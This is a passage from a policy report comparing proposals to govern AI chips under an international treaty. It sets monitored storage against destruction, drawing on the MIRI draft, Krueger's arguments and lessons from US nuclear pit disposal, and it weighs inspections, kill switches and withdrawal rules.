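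The proposals differ most clearly from Pantex in who would keep the inventory. Under the MIRI draft, each country would give the coalition a register of its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Each country would also announce most transfers 14 days ahead. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes that the hardware report its computation directly to an international agency. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, expects a future AI treaty to need some hybrid of existing inspection systems.

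These arrangements would be much better than a secret spreadsheet but, like inspections of declared pits, they would cover only what a country declares. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, so the starting count would be uncertain. Chips sitting in a warehouse are also harder to find than chips running in a large data centre, which draws a lot of power and gives off heat that satellites can detect.

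The draft allows inspections of suspected secret sites, but only if every member of its Executive Council agrees. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services and whistleblowers, although the refusal would be a warning sign.

The US record on pit disposal is a weaker guide to disposing of chips, because a chip should be much easier to destroy than plutonium. But disputes over the method, and changes to it, also delayed pit disposal. The MIRI draft leaves the methods for destroying chips to a later annex, which could lead to similar disputes unless negotiators agreed on the methods first.

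The withdrawal rule seems especially fragile because it would require a country to surrender or disable its chips just when it had decided it needed them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to pursue nuclear weapons. Twelve months' notice would help the other countries only if the departing country followed the rules until it left, since its largest data centres could exceed the training limit in hours.

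### Disabling chips where they are

The MIRI drafters mention a stronger safeguard that they left out. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. They could also make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Plan A relies on a similar idea.

The switch resembles Bunn's proposal to disable pits with wire, but the wire would disable a pit at once, while a chip would keep working until someone used the switch. The switch's value would depend on whether the owner could bypass it. Scher and colleagues, citing an earlier estimate, expect that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure ones might be ready in months.

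### The case for storage

Governments could probably agree on monitored storage sooner than on destruction, because they would give up less. People could keep using existing AI services, and companies would keep their valuable equipment. Scher and colleagues also see continued access to chips as a reason for countries to join, since members would refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

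Storage could also begin quickly. Most chips are in a small number of big data centres, and the drafters hope to monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, although the smallest covered clusters could take two years to find. Governments would then know where most of the chips were if they later decided that the chips were too dangerous to keep. They would also have avoided destroying a valuable industry if the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared.

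The drafters considered destroying the chips but decided that the extra warning time this would give did not clearly justify destroying them. That judgement depends on their confidence that inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden training. They concede that keeping the chips might leave other countries too little time to stop a country that broke the agreement.

### The case for destruction

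The strongest argument for destroying AI chips is that it would slow down a country that later broke the agreement. Without chips or the factories to make them, the country would first have to rebuild an industry, and others would probably notice. The agreement would also depend less on inspectors working out what computers were doing, a task that becomes harder as models improve.

Krueger also argues that removing the hardware would protect freedom. If the chips remain while dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, he expects governments to gradually adopt mass surveillance to control it. He accepts that even with the hardware gone, governments might have to watch people who had worked in the industry. He thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI itself, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently.

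But destruction has to be nearly complete to work. Krueger acknowledges that any effort would miss some chips, and that those chips would matter more as algorithms improved. Governments would also have to close the most advanced chip factories. The most important are those of TSMC in Taiwan, which has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Taiwan would then lose one of its most important industries for an agreement led by the United States and China.

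Keeping the chip factories open could undermine storage as well. In Gan's example, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes development at the start of a pause. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs less than six months, because both countries have kept adding chips. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but the longer a pause lasts while computing power grows, the less time the other country has to respond. Monitored storage would therefore need a limit on new production, which the MIRI draft permits but does not require.
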